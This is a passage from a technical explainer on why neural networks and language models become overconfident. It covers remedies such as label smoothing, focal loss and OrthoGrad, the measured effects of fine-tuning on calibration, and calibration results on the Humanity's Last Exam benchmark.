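where p is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logit difference is p − 0.95. Training raises the difference while p is below 0.95 and lowers it when p is above 0.95. The optimum is at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no finite optimum.

The engineer chooses this ceiling without knowing how accurate the network will be. If the network's confidence reaches the 95% ceiling on every test image, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points if it gets 80% of the images right, and underconfident by 4 points if it gets 99% right.

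*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing improves calibration but hurts distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. After ordinary training, a network's logits for a photograph of a dog can be higher for "cat" than for "truck", reflecting the dog's greater resemblance to a cat. Label smoothing encourages the network to assign equal probabilities to all the wrong classes, which erases some of the information about these similarities.

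Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that label smoothing belongs to a larger family of penalties on the logits. For a two-class linear model, their loss on each example is

(1 − α) ln(1 + e^(−z)) + α f(z),

where z is the logit, counted as positive when the model is right, f is a penalty that grows in both directions, and α sets its strength. With f(z) = z² and α = 0.01, the loss is lowest at z = 2.81, which gives a confidence of 0.94. With α = 0.1, it is lowest at 1.11, which gives 0.75.

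A linear model usually can't give every example the same logit, so it clusters the logits around the target as tightly as it can. This replaces the search for the maximum margin. For normally distributed data, Beck and colleagues prove that the weights point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. Minimizing a squared error around the target gives the same direction. A logit penalty therefore makes cross-entropy behave much like squared error, with an adjustable target. (Squentropy also penalizes logits, but only those of the wrong classes.)

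In their simulations, adding even a weak penalty abruptly changed the direction of the weights. As the penalty got stronger, the direction stayed nearly the same while the norm continued to change. An engineer can therefore adjust α to change the confidence with little effect on accuracy, at least when the data are close to normally distributed. But the target depends only on the penalty, not on the data, so the method does not ensure that confidence matches accuracy.

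### Slowing the growth of confidence

Focal loss lets confidence approach 1 but slows its growth. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, gives the formula

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 0, this is cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the loss on examples the network is already confident about. The survey also shows that focal loss is bounded below by a measure of the distance between the predicted and true distributions, minus γ times the entropy of the prediction. Lowering focal loss therefore tends to favor predictions with higher entropy, which are less certain.

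With two classes and γ = 3, the gradient of focal loss with respect to the logit is 1.29 times that of cross-entropy at p = 0.1, 0.38 times at p = 0.5 and 0.004 times at p = 0.9. In the one-weight model, the logit reaches about 2.9 at t = 10,000, which gives a confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.9999 under cross-entropy.

These ratios help explain a measurement in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), which tracked the norm of the last layer's weights in four networks. Early in training, when many probabilities were low, the norm was larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy. The order reversed at about the time the networks started to become miscalibrated. This timing is consistent with growing weights causing overconfidence, but does not prove it.

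Like squentropy, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability is 0.8 and γ = 3, the expected loss is lowest at an underconfident forecast of about 0.59.

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that the average norm of the logits grew during training. Logit normalization divides the logits by their norm before computing the loss, so the network cannot lower the loss just by scaling them up.

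The engineer must then choose the scale. With ten classes and logits of norm 1, softmax confidence can't exceed 24%. Multiplying the normalized logits by 10 raises that limit to 99.98%. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that the method normalizes the logits only during training and measures confidence afterward from the raw ones. It proposes normalizing them after training instead. This is closely related to temperature scaling, and it in effect gives each input its own temperature because the norm varies between inputs.

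### Removing the gradient that only rescales the weights

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) changed the optimizer instead of the loss. They studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and answers new questions correctly only much later. Their main task was adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. Once the networks had reached 100% training accuracy, the gradients mostly pointed in a direction that multiplied all the logits by a constant. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the weight updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

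Prieto and colleagues call this process naïve loss minimization, because it lowers the loss without changing any answers. Squared error limits it, since the loss rises when logits overshoot their targets. They use this to explain why other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay in shallow networks trained with squared error. Deeper networks did not generalize in the same settings, so squared error alone was not sufficient.

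Their optimizer, OrthoGrad, removes the part of the gradient g that is parallel to the weights w:

g − (w·g / w·w) w.

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the proposed update is (1, 0). The part of the update parallel to the weights is (0.36, 0.48), so OrthoGrad applies only the remainder, (0.64, −0.48). One transformer (the type of network behind most language models) reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps using OrthoGrad with plain gradient descent. Ordinary training without weight decay usually shows no improvement on such tasks. These experiments concerned accuracy, not calibration.

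Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested OrthoGrad on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a ResNet-18, averaged over 20 runs, it lowered the ECE from 0.168 to 0.161, which was not statistically significant. In a larger network, averaged over five runs, it lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.12, a significant difference, and the average largest logit from 12.1 to 8.7. Accuracy barely changed in either network.

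The norm of the ResNet-18's weights was also almost the same in both cases, at 79.72 with OrthoGrad and 79.69 without it. A step at right angles to the weights still lengthens them slightly, as in the example above, where the norm rises from 5 to 5.06. Weight decay, which Hedges used in both cases, would also have limited the difference. Batch normalization rescales the outputs of many layers in a ResNet, so enlarging the weights in those layers doesn't enlarge the logits, and OrthoGrad may have little to remove there.

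After temperature scaling, the ResNet-18 had an ECE of 0.015 with either method. Temperature scaling could therefore remove almost all of the calibration error, while OrthoGrad had prevented a small part of it.

### What stops the growth in practice

Rounding error can stop confidence from growing before any theoretical limit does. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. When the correct class's logit is far enough above the others, the computed loss and the gradient on that logit both become zero. Prieto and colleagues found that this rounding can stop learning before a network generalizes.

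Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, counting all the rival classes together. For bf16, a common 16-bit format, it is about 5.5, or a confidence of only 0.996. The gradients on the wrong classes do not vanish at the threshold, and this imbalance can cause sudden jumps in the loss. In one arithmetic task without weight decay, such a jump lowered test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a corrected formula for cross-entropy, accuracy rose steadily to 85%.

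Barron and colleagues used the corrected formula to see where margins stop growing by themselves. In a small transformer with weight decay, the margins leveled off at about ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that the Adam optimizer uses to avoid dividing by zero. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so its steps stay large even when the gradients are tiny. The steps shrink enough for weight decay to balance them only when the gradients are much smaller than ε. At the default ε of 10^(−8), the margin settles near 18.4, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.99999999. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

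Near certainty was appropriate in this task because each question had only one right answer. With noisy labels, a limit that high would not prevent overconfidence. In the earlier one-weight example, weight decay stopped the logit at 3.36, so the effect of weight decay on confidence depends heavily on the optimizer as well as on the strength of the decay.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured weight growth across 104 saved versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights. The norm of the weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers. The direction of the weights changed less and less between saved versions. The norm also grew in smaller transformers that the researchers trained themselves.

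This growth is much faster than the logarithmic growth in the theory of separable data, and it may have a different cause. Steps of constant length at right angles to the weights would also make the norm grow with the square root of the number of steps, whether or not confidence was rising. Transformers also contain normalization layers, so a larger norm does not necessarily produce larger logits. The measurements therefore show that transformer weights grow, but not that the models become overconfident.

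### The best remedy depends on the optimizer

Morosini and colleagues designed their own remedy, CalMO, which adds two penalties to cross-entropy. The first penalizes predictions that change when the training program makes the most harmful slight alteration to an image that it can find. The second penalizes margins that change quickly as the image changes. Both are meant to keep the margins on training images large when the images change slightly. With SGD, CalMO raised the ECE on training images from 0.000 to 0.004, which means that average confidence fell to 99.6%.

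They compared CalMO with cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss on ResNet-20, using the same four optimizers. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, and SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The table gives the ECE on test images, with the lowest value for each optimizer in bold:

| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
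| SGD | 0.081 | 0.082 | **0.029** | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.059 | **0.042** | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.025 | **0.019** |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.089 | **0.017** |

With the same network and dataset, and cross-entropy alone as the loss, the ECE ranged from 0.020 to 0.081 depending on the optimizer. The loss function therefore did not determine calibration by itself.

For AdamW, Muon and SAM, the winner is uncertain because the two best results differ by less than the variation between runs. The reversal for focal loss is much clearer, since it cut the ECE by about two-thirds with SGD but more than quadrupled it with SAM. The most likely explanation is that SAM already restrained confidence, so focal loss made the network underconfident, although ECE does not show the direction of the error.

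Label smoothing gave the highest accuracy with all four optimizers but never the lowest ECE. With SGD, it raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.0% and left the ECE almost unchanged. The choice of loss therefore depends on whether accuracy or reliable probabilities matter more.

A low ECE can also be misleading. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* shows that trivial adjustments can appear to match the best methods if researchers report only calibration and accuracy, and it recommends also reporting a measure such as log loss. The comparison of the four losses reports only accuracy and ECE. It also leaves out temperature scaling, which lowered the ECE of Hedges's ResNet-18 to 0.015 with ordinary cross-entropy. That network was about as accurate as the SGD one here.

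## Measurements of language models before and after fine-tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, using cross-entropy. To turn it into a chat model, they fine-tune it, usually with cross-entropy on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning) and then with methods that favor the responses people prefer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike cross-entropy, the objectives of these preference methods are generally not proper scoring rules. If the loss affects calibration, preference-trained models should therefore be worse calibrated than their base models. Anyone can test this on the many open models that are available in both versions.

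OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included an early comparison of calibration before and after fine-tuning. The base model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and the fine-tuned version's were less so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this result as evidence that fine-tuning can harm calibration even while it improves accuracy.

Released models can also differ greatly in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The researchers suggested that calibration may improve with scale, though two models of different generations differ in much more than size.

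### Six pairs of open models

Earlier studies tested tuned models only in chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant, so their results could have come from the format instead of the tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two by testing six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Each tuned model answered the questions twice, once in the base model's plain format and once in chat format. The table shows the results for answer probability, with the tuned models' accuracy in chat format.

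| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain format | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
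| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the ECE of every model. The average increase was 0.158, of which 0.131 appeared in the plain format, so the chat format accounts for about a sixth of it. The Brier score, which also improves with accuracy, got worse in all six models even though they became more accurate.

Some of the tuned models were about as overconfident as they could be. A model that gives every answer a probability of 1 and is right 58.1% of the time has an ECE of 0.419, almost exactly the figure for Gemma 3 4B in chat format. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but this model's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that. It fits a calculation on the chosen answer only.)

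### One number often removes most of the error

If tuning has made a model's logits too large by a common factor, temperature scaling should help, as it did with image networks. Temperature scaling normally needs questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids this by choosing the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of a base model. With Gemma-3-12B as the base model, this cut the ECE of GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070. For a Llama-3.1-8B tuned with both supervised and preference training, it cut the ECE on medical questions from 0.252 to 0.054.

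The method uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer, because otherwise the base model's confidence belongs to a different answer. *SupportCal* (2026) found that adding back a moderate share of the questions on which the models disagree can improve calibration, but the benefit shrinks as nearly all of them are added back. Its method, which does not simply discard these questions, had a lower average ECE than the agreement-only method for nearly all the models it tested on two question sets.

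Temperature scaling worked on these models even though a single temperature cannot change which answer a model ranks first, so much of their miscalibration came from the scale of their confidence rather than from lost knowledge. This does not identify the cause, because the same pattern would result from logits growing under cross-entropy or from a preference method that concentrates probability on one favored response.

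### When tuning seemed to help

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 using three ways of measuring confidence. With all three, and across model sizes, the tuned versions had better calibration (lower ECE) and better discrimination (higher AUROC).

Qwen3 is also one of the families in the table above, where tuning multiplied the ECE of the 4B model by more than five. This conflict within one model family probably comes from how the researchers measured confidence, since differences in training can hardly explain it. Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before an answer can have effects this large. Most of the comparisons here found that tuning harms calibration, but the Qwen3 results are a good reason not to assume that it always does.

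### Is stated confidence better?

Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the confidence that fine-tuned models state in words or numbers is better calibrated than their answer probabilities. The finding was encouraging because users of commercial chat models often can't see answer probabilities but can always ask for a percentage. It also suggested that fine-tuning might distort a model's answer probabilities while leaving it able to report its uncertainty in text.

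Later results are less favorable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct, measuring the answer in three ways: as a stated percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the option was correct. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 before tuning to 0.61 after it, in chat format, while the ECE of the probability of "true" rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Stated percentages had the higher ECE in every model, before and after tuning.

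This is a harsher test than asking a model about its own answer, because three of the four options are wrong. A model that states 96% for every option would have an ECE of 0.71, and both tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71. Such a model might look reasonably calibrated if it rated only its own answers and most of them were right. The results therefore don't refute Tian and colleagues, but they show that stated confidence can be a very poor way to identify wrong answers. The results of the study of African languages described earlier also favored answer probability, though not in English.

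Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then kept the question and the option fixed and changed only whether the option appeared in the assistant's message or the user's. The tuned models were more confident when it appeared in the assistant's message, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases. Moving the option to the user's message lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. The weights were the same in both conditions, so this part of the overconfidence depends on the prompt, even if training created the tendency.

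### Languages outside the tuning data

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning on widely used languages also affects calibration in others. They compared released base and tuned models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The tuned models were more overconfident in all the languages, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

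Huang and colleagues also tuned three small models themselves, using only supervised fine-tuning. They used three sets of example conversations and reported detailed results for two of the sets on two benchmarks, GlobalMMLU and the harder MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages. The ECE rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, conversation set and benchmark. In the worst case, Gemma2-2B's accuracy on GlobalMMLU rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, while its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change.

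Both exceptions involve Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX, where the ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after fine-tuning on either set of conversations. The base model was already poorly calibrated on this benchmark. Tuning also raised its accuracy from 23.8% to as much as 31.2%, and greater confidence harms calibration less when accuracy rises too.

Supervised fine-tuning uses ordinary cross-entropy, so these results are relevant to the role of the loss. As a proper loss, cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities on the data it scores, which here were example conversations rather than multiple-choice exams in dozens of languages. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also make a model's internal features less diverse, which other researchers have linked to worse calibration on unfamiliar data.

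They then repeated the tuning with label smoothing, spreading a tenth of the target probability over the whole vocabulary. This lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations. For Gemma2-2B, the ECE fell from 0.317 to 0.044, with an accuracy of 37.0%. Label smoothing makes the loss improper, yet here it gave better-calibrated probabilities. However, the models were small and often scored close to chance on these questions, and a method that discourages confidence has an advantage when accuracy is low.

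### Calibration over the meaning of an answer

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so its probability is easy to read from the model's output. For an open question such as "What is the capital of France?", a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each wording has its own probability, and none of these is the model's confidence that the capital is Paris.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, often with the help of another language model. The most common answer counts as the model's answer, and its share of the responses is the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. In a model that is calibrated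 in this sense, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Base models are not explicitly trained to be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that cross-entropy should produce this calibration anyway. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer on those questions would reduce its log loss. They prove that the link Błasiok and colleagues found between calibration and easy improvements in loss also holds for meanings. That training finds such improvements is still a conjecture.

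A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to start adjusting at the first token, before it has written its answer. It therefore needs an estimate, based on the question alone, of how likely it is to answer "Paris". This leads to three predictions: base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, calibration may fail when a model reasons step by step before answering, and there is no reason to expect calibration after training with a loss other than cross-entropy.

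Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets each of mathematics problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly toward overconfidence.

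Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it might appear in only a modest majority of attempts because many attempts contained mistakes. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer on every question, the most common answer is always correct, but the confidence, measured as the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 60%. The same weights, trained with the same loss, gave calibrated or miscalibrated confidence depending on whether the model reasoned step by step.

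To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models. The add-on learned to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way were better calibrated, as the theory implies.

The study also compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the idea that proper losses preserve calibration, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO stage introduced new data along with the new loss. Huang and colleagues, who measured multiple-choice probabilities instead of sampled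 meanings, found that supervised fine-tuning alone often caused overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast between base language models and image classifiers to when engineers stop training. Engineers stop training a language model before its log loss on held-out text rises, but with image classifiers they watch the error rate and often continue while the log loss gets worse, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100. Both kinds of model are trained with cross-entropy, so on this account overconfidence comes partly from ignoring the loss on new data.

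The study did not test stated confidence, so its results do not cover it. Nakkiran and colleagues also do not expect base models to be calibrated on questions chosen to exploit common human misconceptions, because such questions are not typical of the training text.

### Current models on a very hard exam

Some benchmarks publish the calibration results that developers leave out. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions. Evaluators prompt a model for an answer and a confidence score, and another model checks the answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark reports accuracy and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error of the stated confidence. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

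The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results for individual models as of February 18, 2026. The last column below shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if its stated confidence were 100% on every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
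| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error close to that of GPT-5 Pro, but its higher accuracy left much less room for overconfidence. Its error was nearly as large as it would have been if the model had been completely certain of every answer.

The same arithmetic affects the trend over time. In August 2025 the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. By autumn 2026 the leader had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%. The error fell, but it rose as a share of the error that total certainty would give, from about two-thirds to nearly nine-tenths. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 80.2%, so total certainty would give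 it an error of only about 20%. Calibration errors on this exam will keep falling as models get more answers right, whether or not their stated confidence becomes more informative.

Accuracy does not determine calibration. The models in second and third place on the leaderboard in autumn 2026 had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. A model can evidently reach this accuracy without being certain of nearly everything. We can't tell from the leaderboard which part of training caused the difference, because it includes no base models and developers disclose little about their methods.

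The exam probably overstates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Its organizers accepted only questions that had already defeated several leading models, which favors questions that models get wrong while sounding sure. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes*, a news article on a 2026 study of three OpenAI models, likewise reports that confidence was least reliable on the hardest questions. A model that always states about 90% confidence becomes more overconfident as the questions get harder. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse also estimated that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident.

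### What changes besides the loss

Fine-tuning changes more than the loss. Developers also train the model on new data, in a new format and usually in several stages, and they choose among versions for helpfulness or accuracy, seldom for calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data (text written by other models) as the main causes of miscalibration. They also cite work that attributes miscalibration to preference training, either because the models that score responses rate confident ones higher or because training concentrates probability on one preferred response.

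The way benchmarks grade answers may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average, at 0.1 points. Developers who choose models by such scores will favor those that guess, whatever the training loss.

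Comparing the tuned models in plain and chat formats rules out the chat format as the main cause in the six open pairs. Comparing the Mistral versions separates the effects of supervised tuning and DPO. Neither comparison holds the data fixed while changing the loss. To do that, researchers have to start from one base model and run the fine-tuning themselves.

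## Experiments with supervised and preference fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but it typically makes several passes over a few thousand questions, each usually with a single answer. Some researchers have fine-tuned a known model this way and measured its confidence during training. Others have tried to correct overconfidence in models that had already undergone preference training.

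### One answer per question

Suppose a model answers "Name a fruit" with "apple" half the time, "pear" 30% of the time and "plum" 20% of the time. All three are acceptable, but the training set lists only "pear", without marking the others as wrong. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the probability of "pear" is 1. If each update subtracts the gradient from the logits, the probability of "pear" rises from 0.30 to 0.56 after one update, 0.72 after two and 0.80 after three. The probability of "apple" falls from 0.50 to 0.12 over the same three updates.

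If the training set instead contained ten people's answers, five "apple", three "pear" and two "plum", the loss would be lowest at the original probabilities. The pressure toward certainty therefore comes from the data as much as from the loss. Fine-tuning on one answer per question is close to the extreme case in Thrampoulidis's analysis, where all the logit gaps grow without limit.

Calibration also depends on the number of passes over the fine-tuning data. On the first pass, cross-entropy still penalizes confident mistakes, but by the third the model may have memorized the answers, as image networks do with small datasets.

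### Narrower answers

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning affects a model that gets many attempts at a problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open base model, on 12,000 competition mathematics problems to give the answer without any reasoning. They then sampled many answers to each of 500 new problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was right. This measure is called pass@N, where N is the number of attempts.

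| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but made it much less likely that at least one of 256 attempts would. An example with two problems shows how both can happen. A model that always solves the first problem and never the second scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt scores only 10% with one attempt but 81% with sixteen.

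The table shows a shift from the second kind of model toward the first. If every problem had the same chance of success, a single-attempt score of 4.4% would give 51% with sixteen attempts, and 7.4% would give 71%. The actual sixteen-attempt scores were 30.0% and 22.9%, so after four passes the successes were concentrated in far fewer problems. Chen and colleagues also measured the probability of the answer the model reached by choosing its most likely token at every step. This probability rose with each pass, and by the end only a small part of the highly confident answers were right. They saw the same pattern in a model with 70 billion parameters.

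Easy problems contributed most to the damage. Near the end of the first pass, Chen and colleagues tested how an update on unseen training problems would affect success with 256 attempts. Updates on the easiest problems reduced success, although they had increased it early in training.

The effect was milder when the training data included worked solutions. Between the third and fifth passes, the score with 64 attempts fell only from 61.7% to 60.9%, and confidence in the most common final answer rose slightly. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach different answers by different routes, so its final answer is less fixed from the start.

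#### A loss for many attempts

Chen and colleagues propose a loss that scores the whole set of attempts. If p is the probability of the training answer, the loss is

−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N),

which is minus the logarithm of the chance that the answer appears at least once in N attempts. With N = 1 this is cross-entropy. For larger N, its gradient equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p grows. With N = 256, the factor is 0.58 at p = 1/256, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and about 0.00003 at p = 0.05. Once the model gives an answer a few percent, training on that example practically stops.

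In five passes of training on worked solutions, the new loss with N = 64 raised the 64-attempt score from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered the one-attempt score from 9.9% to 7.8%. Chen and colleagues also applied a version of the loss to each proof step on a benchmark of formal proofs, where the best setting raised the success rate from 37.4% to 39.5%. Five models trained with different settings together proved 43.6% of the theorems, while the cross-entropy model proved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. The combined models did better because their different settings led to different searches.

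The new loss reduces overconfidence, but it is not designed to produce calibration and is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the training set would contain the first with probability 0.8. The expected loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.70 for N = 2 attempts, and 0.501 for N = 256. The nearly even split is a sensible way to divide 256 attempts between two answers, but 0.501 is a poor estimate of the probability that the first answer is right.

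#### The Brier score on tokens

The Brier score remains proper for next-token probabilities. Summed over the vocabulary, the score is B = Σ(p − y)², where y is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others. Its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is −2 × (probability of the correct token) × B, and B is never more than 2. If the correct token has a probability of 0.001, the gradient's magnitude is at most 0.004, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy. At a probability of 0.99, it is at most 0.0004, compared with 0.01.

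Compared with cross-entropy, fine-tuning with the Brier score should learn more slowly from tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, and should also raise confidence more slowly on tokens it already predicts. The model may therefore be less confident after a fixed number of passes through the data, but if each question has only one answer, further training still moves it toward certainty.

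### Changing the targets instead of the loss

If single answers are the problem, training on a whole distribution of answers should fix it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 12 open models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt is a request for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. "Calibration" in the title means that the model's outputs follow the requested distribution. No answer is true or false, so the experiment tests whether fine-tuning can produce the right amount of uncertainty when that amount is known in advance.

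The experiments compared two kinds of target. A soft target gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid outputs are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The soft target for the first digit is 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2". After a "1", it is 0.4 for "0" and 0.6 for "2". A sampled target is a single number drawn from the distribution, and the model is trained on it with ordinary cross-entropy. The training program repeatedly draws new numbers for the same prompt.

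In theory, training on sampled targets should give the same result as training on soft targets. The two gradients are equal on average, so sampling only adds noise.

Both methods brought the models' numbers closer to the requested distribution, typically reducing the distance by a factor of two to four, even on 12 kinds of distribution that were absent from training. The sampled version used 1,988 updates and the other used 189, but when Baldelli and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates, they found no statistically significant difference. Ordinary cross-entropy can therefore train a language model to be uncertain, provided that the model sees varied answers to the same prompt.

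Some of this carried over to ordinary language. When asked for a random city, animal or food, Gemma-3-27B originally put 90% of its probability on an average of 2.3 first tokens, and 5.8% of its answers were distinct. Training on soft targets raised these figures to 63 tokens and 40.1%, and training on sampled targets raised them to 39.4 tokens and 30.0%. Eight of the 12 models gave significantly more varied answers after either kind of training, but the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models gave less varied ones.

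The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on word problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning made the models reason less afterward. On a combined score for several abilities, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with soft targets, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.682 to 0.719. Most models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which is evidence that the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

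### Does confidence still identify good answers?

Fine-tuning can also change how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 ways of computing a confidence score on six models and three tasks. The tasks were translating from English to Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Some scores use token probabilities, while others measure how much the answers vary when the researchers randomly switch off parts of the network.

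The study measures discrimination, which it calls calibration. It discards the least confident outputs first and tracks the average quality of the rest. The resulting prediction-rejection ratio is 1 if confidence ranks the outputs perfectly by quality and 0 if it does no better than chance. Fine-tuning lowered the ratio in 112 combinations and raised it in 104. Of these changes, 43 decreases and 47 increases were statistically significant.

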